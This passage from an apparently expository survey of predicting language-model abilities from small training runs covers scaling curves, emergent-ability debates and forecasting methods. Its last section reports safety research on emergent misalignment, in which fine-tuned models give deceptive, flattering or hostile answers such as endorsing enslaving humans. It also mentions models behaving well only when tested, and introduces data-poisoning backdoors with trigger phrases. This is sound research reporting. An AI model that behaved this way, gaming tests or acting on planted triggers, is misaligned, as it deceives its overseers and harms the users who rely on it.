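- trendless: the score shows no clear relation to the loss
- breakthrough: the score stays flat and then climbs steeply

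The 39 percent is not the success rate of the two-step method. An S-shaped curve describes the breakthrough tests better than a straight line, so the second formula above could fit some of them. Forecasting them is harder, because scores on the flat part of the curve give little indication of where the climb begins. Gadre and colleagues had predicted an average over 17 tests, in which the oddities of single tests partly cancel out.

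Some irregularity may also come from the tests. For instance, Lourie, Hu and Cho noticed that the evaluation software had the wrong answers for Social IQa, so they left that test out of their analysis.

They then showed that the trend depends on which text the loss is measured on. When HellaSwag scores are plotted against loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large corpus, lie on the same curve. When the scores are plotted against loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seem much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, which tests answers in a conversation about a passage, the same switch reverses which corpus looks better. A model's loss on code depends heavily on how much code it was trained on, which has little to do with how well it handles the everyday scenes in HellaSwag or the conversations in CoQA.

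The evaluation procedure matters too. Ten of the tests also appear in DataDecide, so Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints and compared the two sets of curves. Three tests behaved differently:

- CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the older results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. The older version offered fewer answer choices.
- MMLU improved in both, but with a different shape and amount of noise.
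- BoolQ looked trendless in DataDecide, because those models covered too narrow a range of losses to show the trend.

Prompts, answer formats and architectures also differed, so we can't tell from the comparison which change was responsible. Even so, it shows that a developer can't rely on a CommonsenseQA curve from another paper.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Many developers don't need to know a future score. They only want to know whether a new architecture is better than the old one, and for that it would be enough if two models with the same loss always had the same abilities. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They changed one part of the recipe at a time and checked whether the models moved to a new curve of task loss against validation loss. The curves follow

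$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where the two $E$s are irreducible errors, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted.

Model size, context length, learning rate, weight decay and learning-rate schedule had almost no effect on the curve. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba usually moved it slightly. Changing the training data moved it a lot. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens, with losses averaged over five validation sets and over the tests.

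| Training data | Mamba: validation / task loss | Llama: validation / task loss |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 / 3.88 | 3.58 / 4.04 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted text) | 3.41 / 4.70 | 3.41 / 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.61 / 4.75 | 3.58 / 4.78 |

The two Pile models have nearly identical losses despite their different designs. The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same validation loss, 3.58, but their task losses differ by 0.74. Even when the training data is the same, a lower validation loss doesn't always mean a lower task loss. On FineWeb-Edu, Llama has the lower validation loss, but Mamba has the lower task loss.

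Results on individual tests show why the rule fails when the data changes. On MMLU, the Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu has a task loss of 2.24, and the one trained on C4 has 5.33. On HellaSwag, the C4 model does slightly better, with 2.95 against 3.02. Educational pages probably teach a model more about academic questions, while general web text is about as useful for everyday scenes. Average loss hides these differences because a strength on one kind of text can offset a weakness on another. When the data is fixed, models seem to improve on each kind of text in similar proportions, so the average is enough to predict their scores.

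Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers rather than accuracy, so their result covers only the first of the two steps in predicting a test score. They also list possible exceptions. Some published models that use the same embedding table for input and output did not fit the curve, and earlier work found that the relationship between loss and accuracy is different for networks whose depth grows during training.

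In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues call this rule the *perplexity–capability correspondence* and relied on it to compare pre-norm and post-norm models by loss. They don't claim it holds for research on training data, where it fails. This is consistent with the warning about generic text in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, since the DataDecide models differ in their training data.

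The correspondence and the 39 percent result are compatible. Models of every size can lie on the same curve, which bends, flattens or turns back, but small models show only the part at or above the lowest loss they reach.

### Scoring small models on a stronger model's reasoning

On hard tests, accuracy in small models can be useless or worse. On MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy drifted down during training while larger models improved. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* replaces accuracy with a measure called rBridge, which works in three steps:

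1. A frontier model solves each problem and writes out its reasoning.
2. The small model reads the problem and the reasoning, and its loss on each token of the reasoning is recorded.
3. Each token's loss gets a weight based on how confident the frontier model was in that token, and the weighted losses give the score.

The second step helps because written-out reasoning resembles ordinary pretraining text. Across five tests, the small model's loss was about 75 percent lower on this reasoning than on the answers supplied with the tests. The weights are meant to favour tokens that matter to the solution over line breaks and phrasing. Generating the reasoning costs less than $10 per test.

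The study compared a 1-billion-parameter model with 13- and 32-billion-parameter models at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. It fitted a curve relating the small model's measure to the large model's score at most of these points, then used the curve to predict the large model's score at the rest. The errors are averages over six tests of mathematics, science, common sense and coding.

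| Measure taken on the 1-billion-parameter model | Average error at 13 billion (points) | Average error at 32 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.71 | 19.79 |
| Loss on the tests' own answers | 5.17 | 3.28 |
| Loss on the frontier model's reasoning | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| rBridge (the same loss, weighted) | 1.38 | 1.48 |

Nearly all the gain comes from using the reasoning, and the weights add less than a tenth of a point. These errors also come from an easier problem than the ladder's, because the curve is fitted to the large model's own scores and most of the points to be predicted lie between points used in the fit. A developer who hasn't trained the large model yet doesn't have those scores.

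In a second experiment, closer to real use, the study fitted the curve between a 1- and a 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset, then trained both sizes on another for 1 trillion tokens and predicted the larger model's scores from the smaller one's. The predictions were close on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (8.2 percent predicted, 8.3 actual), and on ARC-Challenge (52.3 predicted, 51.5 actual), but almost 10 points too high on CommonsenseQA (54.3 predicted, 44.6 actual). They were right about which dataset was better on all five tests. This is encouraging, but the experiment compared only one pair of datasets, and their scores on MATH500 were 2.8 and 3.6 percent, a difference of four problems out of 500.

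The evidence is broader for ranking datasets. On the 25 DataDecide recipes, with a target model of 1.2 billion parameters, rBridge matched the decision accuracy of the best alternative measure using at most one-hundredth of the compute. This comparison used only two fairly easy tests, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because the harder ones were too noisy at the target size.

### Learning the curve from other training runs

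In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predict test accuracy with a neural network instead of a chosen formula. They trained the network, which has 19.5 million parameters and is called NeuNeu, to extend the accuracy curves of other models, using 144 DataDecide runs and 66 tests. Its inputs are a model's accuracies so far and the probabilities that model gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. The individual probabilities contain information that an average loss discards.

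Given the first 20 percent of a run, NeuNeu predicted the remaining accuracies with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for the S-shaped logistic curves used above. The logistic curves were given the true later losses, which a real forecaster would have to predict, but not the run's early accuracies. Those early accuracies turned out to matter most. A version of NeuNeu given only accuracies, without token probabilities, achieved about 90 percent of the improvement.

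The logistic curves did worst on Pythia and on a 7-billion-parameter hybrid of attention and recurrent layers, where their error was about four times as high as on new seeds of familiar runs. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed formulas generalise poorly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding suggests a more specific reason, at least for Pythia, which was trained on different data from the runs used to fit the curves and so should have a different curve from loss to accuracy.

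NeuNeu also correctly predicted 76.6 percent of the time which of two runs would finish with the better score, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curves. It can help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run. It can't replace small runs in planning a large one, because a fifth of the large run must be finished before it can make a prediction. For a run like the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, that fifth takes about 15 times the compute of the entire ladder.

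### Forecasts beyond pretraining

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which can change their scores considerably. The rBridge study tested one step of post-training, supervised fine-tuning. After the 13-billion-parameter model had one pass of it, rBridge scores from the 1-billion-parameter pretrained model still predicted the larger model's results on four tests, with an average error of 1.30 points. Fine-tuning the small model too and predicting from its accuracy gave an error of 5.25 points. But all the fine-tuned models came from one pretraining run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can compare different recipes after fine-tuning. The Muon and AdamW results described earlier are a reason for caution, because which optimizer was better after fine-tuning depended on the length of pretraining.

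None of these studies forecasts scores after reinforcement learning, and their success with pretrained and fine-tuned models may not carry over. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model learns from its own attempts, so what it can learn depends on what it can already do. Suppose each model gets eight attempts at a problem. A large model that succeeds one time in five has an 83 percent chance of solving it at least once, and training can reinforce that solution. A small model that succeeds one time in a thousand has a 0.8 percent chance. The small model would receive no reward on most such problems, so a failed small run would reveal little about whether the same training would work on the large model. Easier problems would give the small model some rewards to learn from, but the small run would then differ from the planned large run in its data as well as its size.

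## Which abilities appear only above a certain size?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". These abilities are the hardest to forecast from small runs, because the small models' scores stay flat as model size increases.

The standard example of an ability that appears only above a certain size is addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes in 2020. OpenAI showed each model a few solved sums followed by a new one, and counted only exactly right answers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved less than 1 percent of three-digit sums, while the 13-billion-parameter version solved 8 percent and the 175-billion-parameter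 version solved 80 percent. Loss on ordinary text, by contrast, falls smoothly over such a range. The paper compares loss to a seasonal average of the weather, and a specific ability to the weather on a single day, which is harder to predict.

Wei and colleagues list dozens of similar cases. One is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's compute and without the redesign OpenAI had suggested. So when scores stay at chance as models grow, the cause can look like a design flaw even though the model only needs to be larger or to train for longer.

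### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that these jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gets one token of an answer right, and suppose that errors at different tokens are independent. If an answer has $L$ tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, then

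$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

In the table, $p$ rises in equal steps and each answer has 10 tokens.

| Probability that each token is right | Answers entirely right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Judging by the middle column, the ability arrives in the last step. The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount every time.

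The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's addition look less sudden. If a three-digit sum needs three correct digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score. That gives less than 22 percent for the models under 6 billion parameters, 43 percent at 13 billion and 93 percent at 175 billion. The last step is still large, but it covers a thirteenfold increase in size, and the 13-billion-parameter model was already far above the 10 percent that guessing a digit would give. These figures are rough because some sums have four digits and because, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, errors in neighbouring digits aren't independent.

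"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the argument that sudden jumps in ability come from how the ability is measured. It used four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same outputs were rescored by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. A short test can also make a weak ability look absent, since a model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. On larger tests, even the smallest model scored above chance.

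Multiple-choice grading can also hide gradual progress, as in the DataDecide comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the abilities hand-labelled as emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, were scored by either multiple-choice grading or exact matching. This share is informative because BIG-Bench often scores one test in several ways, so other scores were available.

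Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tests, the loss on the right answers improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat. They pointed out that no one can tell from this at what size accuracy will start to rise. A smoothly improving loss can also hide real differences in what models do. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, a 2020 OpenAI paper, gives an example in which models name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models give almost no probability to either right answer, larger ones answer "George Washington" to both questions, and only still larger ones get both right, although the loss on the right answer improves smoothly throughout.

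There is also a practical objection to replacing an all-or-nothing score with a smoother one. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Anyone who wants to know when a model will become useful or dangerous may therefore care about the all-or-nothing score, and the smoother score helps only if they can use it to predict that one.

### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps in ability that remain when the scoring method changes. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in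 English and Chinese), models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so Du and colleagues define emergence by loss instead of size. By this definition, a smaller model can gain an ability if longer training brings its loss low enough. Their 28 shorter runs, each on at most 500 billion tokens, never scored clearly above chance on the four tests.

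Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two measures that change gradually. The probability of the right answer stayed flat and then rose at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, began to improve earlier, but they note that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the task. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 1 scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, for an average of 1.5. If it gives every option 25 percent instead, its score halves to 0.75 (lower is better), though its accuracy is still no better than chance. This weakens part of Schaeffer and colleagues' case, because they relied on the Brier score when they made the emergent abilities of LaMDA, a Google model, disappear.

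The figure of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer. The format of the questions may also matter, as it did for MMLU in the ladder experiments, but it can't fully explain the threshold. Du and colleagues found no threshold in their models on RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, and they suggest that MMLU has one because it is harder.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

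Nearly all of these graphs show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds at each size to see how much luck matters. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. To make this possible, the researchers had the models write the answer backwards and gave them hints about each digit's position.

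At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, but the score of the most typical run jumped when the successful group became the larger one.

Suppose the chance of success is 20, 50 and 80 percent at three model sizes, and a researcher trains one model at each size. The probability of a failure followed by two successes is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32 percent, and the probability of two failures followed by a success is the same. The researcher therefore has a 64 percent chance of seeing a clean threshold, which is equally likely to appear at the second size or the third.

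Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced exact matching with a smoother score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, which has no cutoff. I think this is the best evidence that some jumps are real, although it also means that the size at which one run jumps may be a poor guide to when the next run will.

The researchers did find a true minimum size. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when they varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Single-layer networks added perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but never succeeded on longer numbers, however wide they were. A three-layer network of the width used in the depth series has only about 9 million weights in its layers, by the usual formula. Most runs succeeded only at sizes above the minimum.

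*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes another such limit, a retrieval task that transformers can't solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result shows that some abilities depend on size however they are scored, but it doesn't show that GPT-3's addition is one of them.

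Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on MMLU. Training language models from scratch 80 times was impractical, so they randomised the last attention layer and the output table of a finished model and trained it further on news mixed with MMLU questions. With 10 percent MMLU in the mixture, the versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it didn't give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. All 80 versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as guessing or better.

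The difference between the two models may not be due to size alone, because the larger one went through the data five times and the smaller one only twice. The difference also mostly reflects whether a model relearned the answer format, and every version started from a network that had already been trained. The addition experiment is cleaner evidence, though it is further from ordinary language modelling.

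If success near the threshold depends on luck, repeating small runs might reveal an ability before models are large enough to learn it reliably. When 5 percent of runs succeed, 20 runs have a 64 percent chance of including at least one success. The repeated Pythia runs, at up to 410 million parameters, would be well suited to testing this on ordinary text.

### Can simpler text lower the threshold?

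Models trained on TinyStories write coherently at a few million parameters, so restricting the data can lower some thresholds. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) asked in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* whether it also lowers the threshold for answering test questions. They took their training text from a large, mostly web-based corpus rather than having a large model write it. They kept passages made up almost entirely of words from a list of 21,036, taken from transcripts of speech to children. This left 22 billion tokens, on which they trained models with 100 and 165 million parameters. They also removed test questions that use words outside the list.

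The 165-million-parameter model averaged 64 percent on the filtered tests with no examples in the prompt, compared with 62 percent for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. Guessing would give 45 percent. Muckatira and colleagues conclude that simpler language lets such abilities emerge in smaller models.

The average depends heavily on two of the eight tests. The small model led by 15 points on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and by 29 points on RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another. Pythia led on four tests, including school science by 14 points, and the other two were ties. The RTE lead may also amount to only four questions. All eight models' scores on the filtered version of the test are multiples of one fourteenth, rounded to two decimals, as they would be if only 14 questions had passed the filter.

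On the unfiltered tests, the 165-million-parameter model averaged 56 percent, about the same as the 160-million-parameter Pythia. Training on simple text therefore didn't make it better at language in general, which agrees with what Velasco and Roque found for simplified web pages.

Adding four examples to the prompt lowered the average score on seven filtered tests from 62 to 54 percent. Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean both following a prompt without further training and learning from examples in the prompt. The simplified text may have reduced the model size needed to follow a prompt, but these models showed no sign of learning from examples.

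### Fine-tuning as an early sign

A developer who can see only a flat line may be able to move the threshold within reach. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that models begin to improve on a test at a higher loss, and so earlier in their development, if they first train on examples of the task. More examples move the threshold further. This gives a way to forecast it:

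1. Take checkpoints of a model that is still at chance and fine-tune each on different numbers of examples, $D$.
2. For each $D$, find the loss $E$ below which the fine-tuned checkpoints start to improve.
3. Fit the curve $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$, where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

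In practice, Snell and colleagues fit the last steps together. They used checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open model family, for the fit, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in loss. They also left out later checkpoints to measure how early the method works. It could forecast ahead by a factor of about four in compute on MMLU and GSM8K, and about two on CommonsenseQA and on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement.

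The margin of 0.1 is generous. With the Chinchilla constants, lowering the loss by that much at around 10²² FLOP takes five to six times the compute. A forecast could therefore count as a success even if its error, measured as a multiple of compute, was larger than the increase in compute it extrapolated across, although many of the actual errors were much smaller.

The second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on a different corpus from the first, and it begins to improve on MMLU at a higher loss on C4. So the training data can move a threshold even when researchers measure every model's loss on the same text. Using fits to only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the method correctly predicted which version would improve first.

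For a harder case, Snell and colleagues used APPS, a set of programming problems. Even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16 percent of them. They forecast that a model trained on the same data would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test this on. They also don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up the learning of a new one.

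### Which minimum sizes still stand?

Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that better data or training could lower the model sizes at which the abilities on their list appear. Arithmetic is a good example. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023), GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters, learned to add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers after fine-tuning on numbers split into digits. GPT-3 had done poorly on these problems, and prompting it with split numbers made its results worse, so splitting the numbers helped only as part of training.

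Smaller models can now also learn addition from ordinary pretraining. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scores 99 percent on simple addition without fine-tuning. OLMo 2 has a twenty-fifth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3, but it was trained on 3.95 trillion tokens, which brings its compute to about half of GPT-3's, so the minimum scale for addition has fallen much more in parameters than in compute.

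Step-by-step reasoning also appeared first in large models and later in smaller ones. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the examples in the prompt show intermediate steps, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. Wei and colleagues report that this beat direct answers on mathematics problems only in LaMDA models of about 68 billion parameters or more (their text says roughly 100 billion). Two years later, Du and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model solved some GSM8K problems this way. A model too weak to learn from its own attempts can still learn from a larger model's solutions. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from its much larger R1, and reported that it solved over 80 percent of MATH500.

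Researchers also test whether a model learns from the examples in its prompt by swapping their labels, so that praise is labeled "negative" and complaints "positive". A Google team reported in 2023 that the 540-billion-parameter PaLM tended to follow the swapped labels, while the 8-billion-parameter version mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings.

The table collects these reports. The sizes in billions are the developers' own, and at that scale the embedding tables make little difference.

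| Ability | Smallest size reported | Data and training | Measure and date | Smaller since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly grammatical stories | 2.4 million, without embeddings | TinyStories, pretraining | GPT-4's marks, 2023 | Yes: 1.25 million in all, on SimpleStories (2025) |
| Consistent stories | 2.4 million, without embeddings | TinyStories, pretraining | GPT-4's marks, 2023 | Unclear, because later graders and prompts differ |
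| Gaining from examples in the prompt | No gain at 165 million | Web text with a limited vocabulary, pretraining | Average of seven tests, 2024 | Continuing a repeated pattern needs only two layers |
| Three-digit addition | 13 billion (8% right) | GPT-3, broad text, prompting | Exact answers, 2020 | Yes: 7 billion on simple sums (2025) |
| Long addition | 40 million (8 digits) | LaMDA, fine-tuning on written-out steps | Whether the steps help, 2021 | Yes: about 9 million without embeddings, on 40 digits, in some runs |
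| Step-by-step mathematics | 68 billion | LaMDA, prompting | Whether the steps beat direct answers, 2022 | Yes: 6 billion by prompting (2024), 1.5 billion by fine-tuning (2025) |
| Following swapped labels | 540 billion | PaLM, prompting | Share of answers that follow the new labels, 2023 | Unclear |

The only strict size requirements here are minimum numbers of layers or heads, and they are so small that very few language models fail to meet them. An induction head needs two layers, for example, and long addition needs three. Size probably also limits how many facts a model can store, but the experiments with invented biographies showed that this limit depends on the data.

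The model size needed to write stories depends most on the training data. For addition and mathematics, the size needed has changed most with training, through more tokens, fine-tuning or solutions from larger models. Part of the jump in addition scores comes from exact-match scoring, which makes steady improvement look sudden, and part of the jump in MMLU scores comes from the answer format.

It is harder to tell whether the ability to follow swapped labels in a prompt appears only above a certain size, because the Google comparison changed size and training compute together. Fine-tuning a small model on swapped labels wouldn't settle this, because the model could then learn the swap from its training instead of the prompt. A fairer test would train small models for much longer on ordinary text, with several seeds, and measure the probabilities of both labels as well as the final answers.

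## Which safety findings can be made in small models, and which need large ones?

Safety researchers can study a harmful behaviour before it appears in a widely used model by building a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to show the behaviour. A small model is enough for this if it can learn the behaviour. Behaviours that arise without deliberate training are harder to study in small models, because they may depend on abilities that small models lack. For example, a model can't behave well only during tests unless it can recognise a test, so a larger model might do this even if a small one never does.

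### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent misalignment* falls between these two cases. A model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field also gives harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe models that learned to write insecure code and then claimed, in unrelated conversations, that humans should be enslaved. They first found the effect in GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024. "Emergent" here means that the broad behaviour was unplanned, and doesn't imply a minimum model size.

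Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in smaller open models in 2025, using new training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations that later studies have reused. A model with 3 billion parameters is large enough to show the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model of that size on each set, and 27 to 35 percent of its answers to questions from other fields were misaligned. An answer counts as misaligned if a grading model scores it low for alignment but finds it coherent.

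These rates depend heavily on the questions asked. On nine other prompts, the same three models gave misaligned answers 39 to 51 percent of the time, so we can't learn how the effect changes with model size by comparing rates from different studies.

Low rates are also hard to interpret. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues measured rates under 10 percent in Llama and Gemma models trained on the sports data. Gupta and colleagues got rates of 5.9 and 4.5 percent after fine-tuning on harmless data about odd tastes. A researcher who finds a rate of 5 percent in a small model therefore needs to compare it with the rate after training on harmless data before blaming the harmful content.

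### Does the effect grow with size?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A grading model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

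GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (235 billion), showed it with both random seeds. The insecure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than the secure one, while the gaps for Qwen3 were 1.0 and 1.2 points. Across all 13 models, the size of the gap correlated with parameter count at 0.67. Most of that correlation comes from models above 200 billion parameters, and the parameter count used for GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

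Size can't be the whole explanation, because the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is just as large and showed a significant effect with only one seed. The training data matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein used bad medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they trained showed the effect, though the correlation with size was even higher, at 0.90. Part of that result may be ordinary learning of the task, since some test sentences were about human safety, which bad medical advice directly concerns.

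The length of training could also produce an apparent threshold. Every model in the code experiment trained for about 40 steps, and those that became misaligned had first learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. Smaller models might reach the same point with more steps, but the experiment didn't test this.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their measure is

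$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

or the share of the possible increase that actually happened. A rise from 10 to 55 percent gives 0.5. The table shows averages over behaviours and datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Average $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |
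| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The rank correlation between size and $\Delta$ in this table is about −0.1. The two extreme results, from Ministral and Qwen3.8, should be read with caution. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left part of it unchanged. Each model was fine-tuned only once per dataset.

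The two studies are compatible. Up to 70 billion parameters, a model's family seems to affect its susceptibility more than its size does, and the evidence that larger models are more susceptible comes mainly from models above that size. A researcher can therefore study the effect in a small model, but one resistant small model doesn't show that a larger one is safe to fine-tune. Neither study fine-tuned a closed model newer than GPT-4o.

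### What the small versions made possible

Small models let researchers train many versions and look inside them. Most of this work uses *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. Turner and colleagues produced broad misalignment with the simplest possible kind of adapter, which can push the hidden state in only one direction. They also saw a sharp transition during training, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026).

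Rao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on alternating phases of bad and good financial advice. The adapter's direction turned sharply in the first phase but not in later ones, and such turns didn't consistently match changes in the model's answers. When the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model so thoroughly that more bad advice had no effect. Once the lengths were matched, more bad advice made the model misaligned again. Controls like this are much easier to run on a small model.

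Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads behind the effect in their three 3-billion-parameter models. They copied the output of one head at a time from a misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the hidden state towards its misaligned version. For each model, they listed the five heads, out of 368, that moved it furthest. Three heads appeared on all three lists. If the lists were random, the chance of even one head appearing on all three would be about one in a thousand.

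Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the five heads' outputs with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23 percent in the medical model, from 51 to 12.5 percent in the financial one and from 42 to 11 percent in the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. These tests used only nine prompts. All three models started from the same weights, so the result shows a common mechanism in one small model, and they didn't look for it at any other size.

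The shared heads may also be specific to one kind of training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions in which different datasets shift the hidden state in models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), while those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. All three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets consist of advice, so a fourth model trained on code would be a good test of their circuit.

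This dependence on data may explain why insecure code has so little effect in small models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues saw an effect from code only in the programming versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model is more misaligned on questions that the original model represents as similar to the training data. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment. Researchers who used only insecure code could easily conclude that the effect requires a minimum model size when the cause was a poor match between data and questions.

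Stopping training early is the most practical remedy for misalignment so far, and finding it took large models because the benefit couldn't have been seen in models that never became misaligned on code. Misalignment came late in the code experiment, so Schreiber and Goldstein could often stop training before it appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, a checkpoint without significant misalignment had at least 90 percent of the coding skill. OpenAI doesn't release checkpoints of GPT-4o during fine-tuning, so the researchers lowered its learning rate instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the skill. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping before it meant losing much of the trained skill.

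### How many bad documents does it take?

In *data poisoning*, an attacker publishes text on the web in the hope that developers will train on it. This text can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Researchers create backdoors on purpose, so small models can show that an attack is possible. To judge the risk to a large model, researchers also need to know whether the attacker must control a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents.

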